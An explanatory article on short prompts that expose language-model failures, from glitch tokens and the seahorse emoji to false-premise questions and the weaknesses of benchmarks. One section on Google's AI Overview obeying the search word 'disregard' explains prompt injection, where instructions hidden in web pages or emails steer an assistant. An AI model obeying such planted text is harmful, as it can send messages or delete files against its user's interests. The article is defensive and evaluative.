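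Their repair reveals more about the cause. For each glitch token, they searched for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string, and substituted it before the model received the prompt. The model and the visible text stayed the same. This fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens across the ten models. In one example, a model described a fort-building game when the prompt contained "fortawesome" as a single token. With the substitute tokens, it described an icon library, as it did when the user typed "fort awesome" with a space.

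Splitting a token differently while keeping the string the same directly tests whether the token is the problem, and in most cases it evidently was. But the choice of split matters. When Tang and colleagues undid the last merge that had formed each glitch token, they fixed only 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen. They also damaged normal tokens, because undoing the merge that makes "rastructure" prevents the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

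### An emoji that does not exist

The seahorse emoji has a meaning for the model but no token, the reverse of a glitch token. No such emoji exists, but in 2025 users found that when they asked for one, ChatGPT and other assistants often said there was one, produced a fish or a horse, corrected themselves and tried again, sometimes many times in a row.

Theia Vogel, a programmer who studies the inner workings of language models, investigated this with the logit lens, the technique that Datta and colleagues used for letter counts. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes her suggestions for why the models expect the emoji to exist. Many people believe it exists too, and the training data includes their writing. The belief is also a reasonable guess, since Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, includes many other sea animals. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

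The false belief alone would produce only a wrong "yes". The repeated attempts come from the way a model turns its hidden state into a token. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation of this step, which it credits to Brian Huang. To write "hello", a model must build a hidden state similar to the output vector for "hello". The last step compares the hidden state $h$ with the output vector $w_i$ of every token in the vocabulary:

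$$z_i = h \cdot w_i$$

The result $z_i$ is the token's score. For an emoji that exists, such as the fish emoji, the model combines something like "fish" with something like "emoji", and the output vectors for the fish emoji match that combination well. The same principle applies when an emoji takes more than one token to write.

For the seahorse, the model combines "seahorse" and "emoji" in the same way. The combination makes sense, so nothing has signalled a problem so far. But no token or series of tokens stands for a seahorse emoji, so the highest scores go to similar emojis, such as other sea animals or a horse. The software picks one and adds it to the reply.

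The mismatch becomes part of the text that the model continues only after it has written the wrong emoji. That text now introduces a seahorse but shows a different animal, so a correction is a likely continuation. If the correction still assumes that the emoji exists, the model builds the same combination again and produces another neighbouring emoji. The loop ends when the model stops correcting a wrong emoji or writes that there is no seahorse emoji.

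This account fits the replies well, but the logit lens can't establish all of it. *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the technique, warns that it shows "some of what is going on, not all of it." The lens can show that a layer's hidden state resembles "horse" or a piece of an emoji, but not that the model has a single idea of a seahorse emoji or that this idea causes the loop.

Two prompts would separate the effect of the false belief from the effect of the missing token. In the first, the tester asks whether the emoji exists and allows only "yes" or "no". In the second, the tester says that it doesn't exist and asks for it anyway. If the account is right and the correction removes the false belief, the model should decline instead of starting the loop.

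### Questions without a sensible answer

A prompt can also presuppose something false while using only common words. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it answered "one eye". It also answered that a quoit contains three bonks and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked who was president of the United States in 1700, it named William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania. Lacker calls answers like this last one good guesses "in a sense", because the people it named held power over a territory connected with the later United States.

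Lacker's prompt began with several sensible questions, each followed by its correct answer, and GPT-3 had to continue the text. Lacker points out that none of the examples showed how to respond to nonsense.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded by changing the introduction. He described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions but replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he added two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject such questions. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested an extended version of this prompt at temperature 0 and reports how often GPT-3 classified each kind of question correctly:

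| Kind of question | Example | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Should advertising be outlawed? | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible, but meaningful | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Meaningful, but unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |

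GPT-3 first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. It accepted the question after two sensible examples beginning with "How" were added to the prompt, and the score for common facts includes this later result.

The table also leaves out the post's hardest test, in which GPT-3 received eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense in the prompt. It rejected six of them, responding "yo be real" to questions such as "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "Where do people learn to play piano?" The instruction did change GPT-3's answers, but the model was relying partly on how closely a question resembled the examples.

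The same dispute returned in 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter criticized GPT-3 in The Economist. His article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, presented GPT-3's answers to absurd questions as evidence that it did not understand the concepts in them. The wiki page *Douglas Hofstadter* reproduces a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which GPT-3 is asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge and guesses 2017.

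The LessWrong user rictic replied in the post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* with another "yo be real" instruction, and GPT-3 could then often identify the nonsense. This is good evidence against the claim that GPT-3 had no information to separate sense from nonsense, but weaker evidence that it understood the questions.

One commenter explained why with an argument about probabilities. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model needs strong evidence before it treats a question as one. An instruction that announces nonsense makes the job easier. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a question are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

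$$\frac{P(\text{nonsense} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{sense} \mid \text{question})} = \frac{P(\text{question} \mid \text{nonsense})}{P(\text{question} \mid \text{sense})} \times \frac{P(\text{nonsense})}{P(\text{sense})}$$

The commenter guessed that the probability of nonsense might be 1 in 10,000 without the announcement and 1 in 3 with it. To reach 80% confidence that a prompt is nonsense, a model would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000 in the first case but only by 8 in the second. An unusual pair of words such as "transport" and "Egypt" might multiply the odds by 8 even if the model doesn't understand why a country can't cross a bridge.

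Davis (2022), Marcus's co-author on the earlier GPT-3 tests, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. His prompt allowed three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question, and "yo be real" for nonsense. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, an odd question with a clear answer, and when asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Davis reports every question he asked with this prompt, not just the failures, but there were only about two dozen.

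Other people who tried the instruction got mixed results. In one commenter's test, GPT-3 dismissed a question about the great-grandparents of Warren Harding, a US president. When another commenter repeated it, GPT-3 gave several sets of names across different runs, some apparently invented. Each reply also becomes part of the text that GPT-3 continues, so one absurd answer makes the next more likely. A fair test would ask each question repeatedly, in a new conversation each time.

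Hofstadter's questions tested GPT-3's default behavior, while rictic's tested what it could do with help. The default matters because people who rely on a model to notice a mistaken assumption won't usually warn it that the question may contain one. Later training has changed the default. A commenter reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's examples without special instructions when it came out at the end of 2022.

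Models continued to accept false premises in questions. In April 2025, users of Google Search discovered that they could invent a saying, add the word "meaning", and often get a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above the search results. According to one summary, "You can't lick a badger twice" means that nobody can be tricked a second time.

A person might interpret the phrase the same way, since it resembles real proverbs about being fooled twice. The mistake was to present that interpretation as the meaning of an established saying. Someone who searches for a phrase followed by "meaning" implies that it has one, and in ordinary text an explanation nearly always follows such a request. A search engine could have checked whether anyone had used the saying before, and finding no results should have counted against explaining it.

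Wu and colleagues' SaliTrap is a much larger test of false premises, but it contains only impossible tasks. The small GPT-3 tests were better in this respect because they also included sensible questions. The rejected questions about pianos and rainbows show why a test needs these.

### A search term read as an instruction

In May 2026, when people searched Google for the word "disregard", presumably to find its definition, the AI Overview treated the word as a command. According to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026), it replied, "Understood. Message disregarded," and a dictionary definition appeared further down the page. Google had introduced a more AI-centred version of its search engine that week.

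The replies varied in wording. Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026) quotes one that began "No problem at all" and offered help with other questions. The fault also affected searches for "dismiss" and "ignore". Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) adds "stop", and Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused, it can't tell if you're looking* (2026) adds "remember". A Google spokesperson told Android Authority that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would follow soon.

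"Disregard" is an ordinary word, but it can be either something to look up or an instruction to follow, depending on the situation. In a search box, a single word is almost always something to look up. In a chat, "disregard" on its own usually means that the user wants to withdraw the last message, so "Understood" is a sensible reply.

Conventional software can keep commands separate from the user's text. A dictionary program receives a word in a field for the search term and never treats the contents of that field as a command. A program that queries a database can send the command and the user's text separately, so a name typed into a form can't change what the database does.

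A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's words and any retrieved web pages as one sequence of tokens, not in separate fields. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to treat each part differently, but the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the model's construction enforces the boundaries. The model can therefore treat a word that is nearly always a command in chats as a command, even when there are signs that the word is a search term.

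Google did not say in that statement what its model received along with the search term, so this explanation is an inference from the replies. Comparing searches would test it. If the model was treating the word as a command, "disregard definition" should have worked better than "disregard", and a verb people rarely use to command a chatbot, such as "evaporate", should have worked normally.

The same weakness is more serious when the text comes from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page or email, hoping that an assistant asked only to summarize the text will carry it out. When the user supplied the word "disregard", the worst result was a useless summary, but an assistant that can send messages or delete files could do real damage by making the same mistake.

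TechYes' *Google ai overviews search disregard* (2026) reports that by the afternoon of Friday 22 May, Google was showing no AI Overview for "disregard" and was listing news stories about the fault first, so the public could no longer reproduce the original reply. Removing the summary for one word stops that reply but doesn't show whether the model can now tell a search term from an instruction.

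## Why do standard benchmarks miss these failures?

Users, not benchmarks, brought the car wash question, the seahorse emoji and Google's trouble with "disregard" to public attention. A benchmark can reveal a fault only if it includes a question that triggers it. Even then, the fault may barely affect the average score, or the answer may have been in the model's training data.

### Questions that people find hard

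Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can't separate the good models from the best, so researchers write a harder one. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models score above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects. To replace it, the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a large group of contributors created Humanity's Last Exam, which has questions at the frontier of human knowledge. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) mentions one about translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone.

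Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organizers rejected any that a leading model could answer. At the exam's release in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney. The selection was adversarial, but it drew from a pool of graduate-level questions. Filtering could only remove questions from that pool, and experts asked for the hardest problem in their field had no reason to submit one about the letters in "strawberry".

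As benchmark designers look for harder problems, they move further away from short, unusual prompts. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has begun to collect mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Its *RIP classic benchmarks* presents this as one response to models catching up with the top human experts.

Language models are quickly catching up with even very hard benchmarks, such as Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The score is good evidence that Astra can solve such problems. But a mathematics problem has to state its conditions precisely, so Tier 4 doesn't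 test whether a model notices a condition that the user left out.

### What an average conceals

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and five of them require a model to know the letters inside words. Two models do equally well on the other 995, but one gets all five letter questions right and the other gets none. Their scores differ by 0.5 percentage points.

A difference that small is easy to mistake for chance. If the questions are a random sample of all those the benchmark could have included, a score $p$ on $n$ questions has a standard error of

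$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

for a model that is right 90% of the time. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 1.9 percentage points either way. That is almost four times the loss from the letter questions. Shrinking the margin to 0.5 points would take nearly 14,000 questions. Comparing the two models question by question would be more precise, but most leaderboards publish only the totals.

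The same five answers are informative when examined separately. A model that got 90% of letter questions right would miss all five only once in 100,000 attempts, so a score of 0 out of 5 is strong evidence of a weakness. It is weaker evidence of how severe the weakness is, because a model that got half of such questions right would still miss all five one time in 32.

Some benchmarks do report scores by topic. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open models thousands of quiz questions sorted into 24 categories. Ministral-8B scored 27 percentage points lower on music than on history, a gap its overall score would have hidden. However, a breakdown reveals a weakness only if somebody thought of the right category. A benchmark sorted by school subject could contain all five of the letter questions but spread them across several subjects.

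### Single versions and leaked answers

Most benchmarks include only one form of each question, so they can't show whether the model would notice a change that reverses the answer. The altered riddles and the matched pairs in CORE-100 are meant to test this. A result from ARC-AGI-3 shows how much one version can mislead. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 as a test of how well models handle unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

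The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness, the software that connects a model to a game. The model scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Anyone who saw only the first score would have thought the model had nearly mastered the task.

Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a benchmark but has memorized the answers to a quarter of them. If the memorized questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its score will be

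$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.70$$

The extra ten points don't measure how well the model would do on new questions. Contamination is especially likely to hide famous failures, because people post the question and the correct answer together.

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. In 2024, the page *Simple Bench* described its set of everyday and trick questions as "fully private". Mosolova and Seddah used public quizzes but looked for signs of a leak by searching a 20-terabyte collection of web text for the name of the website that hosts them. The name came up only 214 times, which is reassuring, but the search would miss copies of the questions that don't mention the website.

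### The conditions of the test

A benchmark score depends on the model's settings and software as well as the model itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested the same model with two harnesses, the software that runs a model on the benchmark. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to treat all developers' models alike. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons.

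| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting, and was higher with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the setting hardly mattered. A test at maximum effort may therefore miss failures that users see in an app that runs the model at low effort.

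How testers handle refusals can also change a score considerably. Claude Fable 5 declines some scientific questions for safety reasons. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when the testing company Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, the combined score on a benchmark of graduate-level science was 93.18%, compared with 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures.

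The wording of the prompt also matters. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces the benchmark's standard prompt, which tells the model that it is "an expert at reasoning" who always picks "the most realistic answer", asks it to think step by step, and lists six possible answers. Someone who asks a chat assistant about a car wash provides none of this help. The list alone could help, since an option that mentions the car would point to the fact that the model tends to miss.

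### Exams built for people

Many benchmarks reuse exams that people take, on the assumption that a high score means the same for a model as for a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this assumption holds only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

An exam can cover only a few uses of a concept, but it works for people because their misunderstandings are few and consistent. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions can expose the mistake.

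Mancoridis and colleagues express this formally. An interpretation $f$ of a concept sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions $S$ that only a person with the correct interpretation could answer without a mistake:

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

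The conclusion depends on $f$ being in $\mathcal{F}_h$. A model might have an interpretation that no person would have, answer every question in $S$ correctly, and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. An exam score still predicts how the model will do on similar questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can use the concept elsewhere.

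To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether examples fitted them, writing their own examples, and editing examples to make them fit or stop fitting.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
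|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for judging examples is doubled so that a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing between "yes" and "no", which makes it look worse than the other two rates. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

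The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they believe a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they give no human scores on the same tasks. Plenty of students can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one in correct metre. Some of the failures may reflect the ordinary difference between knowing a definition and having the skill to apply it.

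They partly answer this by crediting a model with passing the keystone only if it judges several examples correctly as well as giving the definition. This improved later performance only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that was right 95% of the time would get all ten right in only about 60% of attempts.

In a second, automated test, models wrote questions about a concept, produced both correct and slightly wrong answers, and graded them. The overall rate was 0.62, which is also doubled, so about 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model may also approve its own mistakes. However, a model that approved every answer would get a rate of 1, the same as guessing, even if it understood all the concepts. The rate therefore reflects both misunderstanding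 and a tendency to approve answers.

In another of their tests, models produced an example and later judged whether it was valid. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves the most, but they had two of the three lowest rates in the automated test. Both results may be right, since the tests used different questions, but they probably don't measure a single defect. The basic argument doesn't depend on the exact rates. It predicts failures like that of the small model in *REL*, which spelled "strawberry" correctly and still counted two r's, a mistake that hardly any person who could spell the word would make.

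### Easy for people, hard for models

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the models of the time still made errors on questions that people find easy. Mosolova and Seddah's quiz questions allow a newer comparison, because the quiz writers labelled each one beginner, confirmed or expert. On the 8,640 questions in French, the 30 models averaged 60% for beginner questions, 52% for confirmed and 48% for expert, so the human labels were a reasonable guide to model performance overall.

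Five French speakers answered questions from the six topics on which the models had done best and the six on which they had done worst. On the unfamiliar topics, where the models had done worst, people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, while the models' scores stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, even at the beginner level.

Mosolova and Seddah take this as a sign that models and people find different questions difficult. The beginner questions support this interpretation, because the models should have scored higher on them if they found them easy. But a score close to guessing can hardly fall further on harder questions, so the flat line is partly inevitable. People also did better than the models on these topics, which is less surprising given that the topics were chosen because the models did badly on them.

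All 30 models missed the same 362 of the 8,640 questions, or 4.2%. If the models had guessed every answer independently, the chance of all 30 missing a given question would be $0.75^{30}$, or about 1 in 5,600, so chance would explain only one or two such questions. The models must often have preferred the same wrong answers. The answer key may also be wrong for some of the 362, since Mosolova and Seddah did not check every question.

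Most of these failures probably come from missing or unretrieved facts, a simpler cause than that of the failures on the car wash question. Only four of the 30 models knew what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant, though all of them knew the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India. Reasoning can't supply a detail from a novel or film that a model never learned. Two of the smaller models improved when Mosolova and Seddah gave them a search tool, which suggests that they lacked the facts or couldn't retrieve them.

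A search tool should help much less with the car wash question, because nearly all models already know that a car has to be present to be washed. A benchmark with more trivia would find more gaps in knowledge but could still miss cases where a model fails to use what it knows.

### Benchmarks made of easy questions

Some researchers collect questions that people find easy. SimpleBench has 213 questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording, and each model answers them five times. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The table combines the SimpleBench website's November 2025 leaderboard with newer scores that the browser company Tabbit recorded on 8 September 2026 in *SimpleBench* (2026).

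| Model | Score | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | November 2025 |
| o1-preview | 41.7% | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | November 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | September 2026 |

Random guessing among six options would score 16.7%. GPT-4o did barely better, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which suggests that the traps drew it towards particular wrong answers. Astra, which solved almost every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, got about one in six of these questions wrong, roughly the same share as the nine people.

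Whether any model has overtaken people is less certain. The introduction on the SimpleBench website still says that people outperform every tested model and gives Claude Fable's 81.9% as the best score. Tabbit has newer figures but warns that it could not recheck them. The nine people answered 25 questions each, 225 in all, so the human average has a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points, even before allowing for differences between people. Claude Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead is well within that margin.

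The ARC-AGI benchmarks are also meant to be easy for people and hard for models, but their standard for "easy" has varied. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten people tried each task, and at least two solved it. The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. That was still far above o3's 3% in April 2025, but most people found these puzzles harder than the question about the car wash.

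For ARC-AGI-3, people solved all the games, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026. The two figures are not on the same scale, because a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that completes a level in 100 actions when a person needs 10 gets only 1% for that level. At first, the human standard was the second-best of ten players, so an ordinary person would not have scored 100% either. ARC Prize later made the standard less dependent on exceptional or lucky players, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. That change makes the March and September scores harder to compare, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise from below 1% to 62.7%.

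These rises show that models can overcome a weakness on questions people find easy, sometimes within months, but not whether the cause was better general reasoning, practice on similar tasks or improvements to the harness. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

Even a benchmark of easy questions can miss a narrow failure if it reports only an average. On SimpleBench, a model that failed all five questions of one kind would lose just 2.3 percentage points. It could still score above the human average, and the total wouldn't show which questions it had missed.

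## How are such prompts found, by people and by programs?

People usually find a prompt like the car wash question by guessing how a model works and writing a question that it would get wrong if the guess were right. Programs can search the same way, with one model writing questions for another. Programs are faster than people, but some of their questions are faulty, so someone still has to check the apparent failures.

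### Seven ways to write a probe

Most short, odd prompts use one of seven moves. Each rests on a different guess about the model:

| Move | Example | Right answer | Guess about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a famous question | You pick one of three glass doors and see the prize car behind it. The host opens another door. Should you switch? | No | It will repeat the answer to the usual puzzle, where switching is better |
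| Ask about something smaller than a token | What is the third letter from the end of "bookkeeper"? | p | It can't easily get at the letters or their order |
| Leave the deciding condition unstated | I need a passport photo taken. Should I go to the shop or send my brother, who is driving past it anyway? | Go yourself | It will choose the convenient option without considering what the errand requires |
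| Assume something false | In which year did Portugal first land an astronaut on the Moon? | It never has | It will supply a year, because such questions usually have one |
| Add an irrelevant detail | A shop sold 12 red mugs and 9 blue ones, 3 of them chipped. How many mugs did it sell? | 21 | It will use every number, as school problems usually require |
| Reverse a known fact | Whose mother was Pauline Koch? | Albert Einstein's | It learned the fact in only one direction |
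| Ask for something that doesn't exist | Name a US state that begins with B. | There is none | It will produce the nearest match |

These examples only illustrate the moves, and a current model may answer all seven correctly.

The reversal works because people write about Einstein and mention his mother far more often than they write about his mother and mention him. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to learn that B is A, and they named this weakness the reversal curse.

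Each guess also predicts that the model should get a similar question right. If the model learned the fact about Einstein's mother in one direction, it should be able to answer "Who was Albert Einstein's mother?" If it can't, it probably doesn't know the fact at all, and the reversal wasn't the problem.

### How to test a prompt

A single wrong reply is easy to get and hard to interpret. The following steps, with the passport photo as the example, make it more informative:

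1. **Start a new conversation** and switch off any memory of earlier ones. An earlier exchange about trick questions could change the model's answer.
2. **Record the conditions**: the model's full name, the date, the reasoning mode and the available tools. Note whether the prompt went through an app, which may add a system prompt.
3. **Write down the right answer before reading any replies**, along with any other answer that would be acceptable. Models can defend wrong answers persuasively, and it is tempting to relax the standard afterwards.
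4. **Repeat the prompt** in new conversations and keep every reply. The number of repeats depends on how precisely the tester needs to know the failure rate.
5. **Reword the question** without changing the answer. The brother could become a neighbour, and the shop could become a booth at the station. If only one wording fails, the weakness is narrower than it first seemed.
6. **Add a control question** that looks similar but has the opposite answer. If the photos are ready and someone only has to collect them, the brother can go.
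7. **Ask some people** the original question without warning them that it's a trick. If many of them would send the brother, the wording may be unclear, or the question may be harder than it looks.

### Who looks for these failures?

Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked abnormal output from language models for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). The interviewees included professors, programmers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Many were trying to get around a model's restrictions rather than test its reasoning, but their motives and working habits are still relevant.

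The people who looked for these prompts did so mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and some were also concerned about the harm models could do. They wrote prompts by hand, used trial and error, and borrowed freely from prompts others had posted. One compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete". They had no agreed name for it, and suggested names ranging from "prompt engineering" to "alchemy" and "spellcasting".

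Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in online discussions, then asked them to recommend others. This method was bound to make sharing look important, because it would miss people who test models alone and never post the results.

A more recent survey, *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), asked 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", the ordinary practice of judging a model by trying it on one's own prompts. 82% had done it, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often used tasks from their own work and compared two models' replies side by side, and some kept test prompts for reuse. Nearly all the volunteers were AI experts or had other technical jobs, so these figures don't describe users in general.

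Itzhak and colleagues also had models rewrite programming questions to suit imaginary users and judge the replies from each user's point of view. In one comparison between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, with a beginner as the user, one model won 3% of the time on the original questions, 6% on neutrally reworded ones and 77% on the personalized ones. The choice of prompt can evidently reverse a ranking, although two of the three judges were the models being compared.

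Studies of other software suggest why users notice faults that specialists miss. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that people recognize harmful behaviour through their own experience and knowledge of the situation where it occurs. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), experts may lack the relevant cultural knowledge or fail to anticipate how people will use a system. The car wash question, a social media post about an everyday errand, fits this explanation, though bad advice about a 50-metre trip is much less serious than the harms these studies examine.

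### The pelican on a bicycle

Some people give every new model the same prompt. The most famous example is from Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, who asks each model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture stored as text that lists shapes and their positions, so a model can draw one by writing. The model has to work out where the wheels, frame and bird belong, usually without seeing the result.

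In his talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison said he had counted 30 significant model releases in six months and was increasingly dissatisfied with leaderboards. A drawing of a pelican on a bicycle can't be marked simply right or wrong, but anyone can see if the bicycle has no pedals.

As the test became famous, readers began to ask whether developers were training their models for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that if a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal the special training. He added that even the best models still drew the pelican badly, and that an OpenAI employee had denied optimizing for such pictures. In April 2026, Willison applauded a collection of images deliberately mislabelled to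 spoil the training data, including a bear on a snowboard labelled as the pelican.

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models each draw all 48 combinations three times, producing 1,008 pictures. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each picture from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together. The experiment cost about $80.

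The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd out of 48. It may just be hard to draw, so Castillo estimated the difficulty of each combination from the average of all seven models. He then checked whether any model did better than expected on pelicans, on bicycles, or on the two together. Only one of these 21 comparisons, Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles, was statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

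This is good evidence against a large advantage for any one developer. However, the margins of error averaged 0.6 points on the five-point scale, so the test could have missed a smaller advantage. It would also have missed an equal advantage for all seven, because that would have looked the same as the pelican being easier to draw. Castillo acknowledges that he didn't check the judge's reliability and couldn't detect general training on SVG drawing, which would have improved all 48 combinations.

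Willison (2026) praised the experiment and called his own test "deeply unscientific". He had tried other animals and vehicles only occasionally. A personal test prompt is useful for a first impression, but testers need control questions like Castillo's to tell whether that impression depends on the one prompt.

### Turning a hunch into a set of tests

Researchers were building systematic tests from such hunches before chat assistants existed. The models they tested are obsolete, so the scores are of historical interest, but the methods are still useful.

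In 2017, Jia and Liang tested programs that answered questions about a short passage. They changed the key words of a question, invented an answer to the changed version, and added the result to the passage as a statement. Suppose a passage says that Marie Lind opened the town library in 1921, and the question is who opened the library. The added sentence might be "Peter Holm opened the town bakery in 1934." A person would ignore it, but the programs often took their answer from such sentences. They seemed to match words in the question instead of working out what the passage said.

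CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, adapts methods that programmers use to test software. The tester lists the abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. For a program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive or negative, the tests might look like this:

| Type of test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
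| Minimum functionality | "The food was not good." | The program rates it negative |
| Invariance | Change "Paris" to "Rome" in a review | The rating stays the same |
| Directional expectation | Add "I will never come back." | The rating doesn't become more positive |

Templates turn each idea into hundreds of sentences by swapping in different foods, cities and adjectives. The last two types of test work even when nobody knows the correct rating, because they only check how the model's rating changes.

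Contrast sets, also from 2020, are closely related to minimal pairs. Gardner and colleagues proposed that a benchmark's creators make small edits to its questions, usually ones that change the right answer. Each question and its edited versions form a small group, and a model passes only if it gets the whole group right.

Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, was a website where people tried to fool a model that answered them live. If a question fooled the model and other people agreed on the right answer, it went into the collection. Researchers could train a better model on these questions and invite people to fool that one too. This kept the questions difficult, but because they were selected for fooling a particular model, any model's score on them depended heavily on which model that was.

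### Letting a model do the searching

According to *AutoBencher* (2024), most earlier projects that searched for difficult questions relied on people to write them. A program can replace the writers by repeatedly proposing a question, giving it to the model under test, judging the reply, and using the result to revise the question or write a new one.

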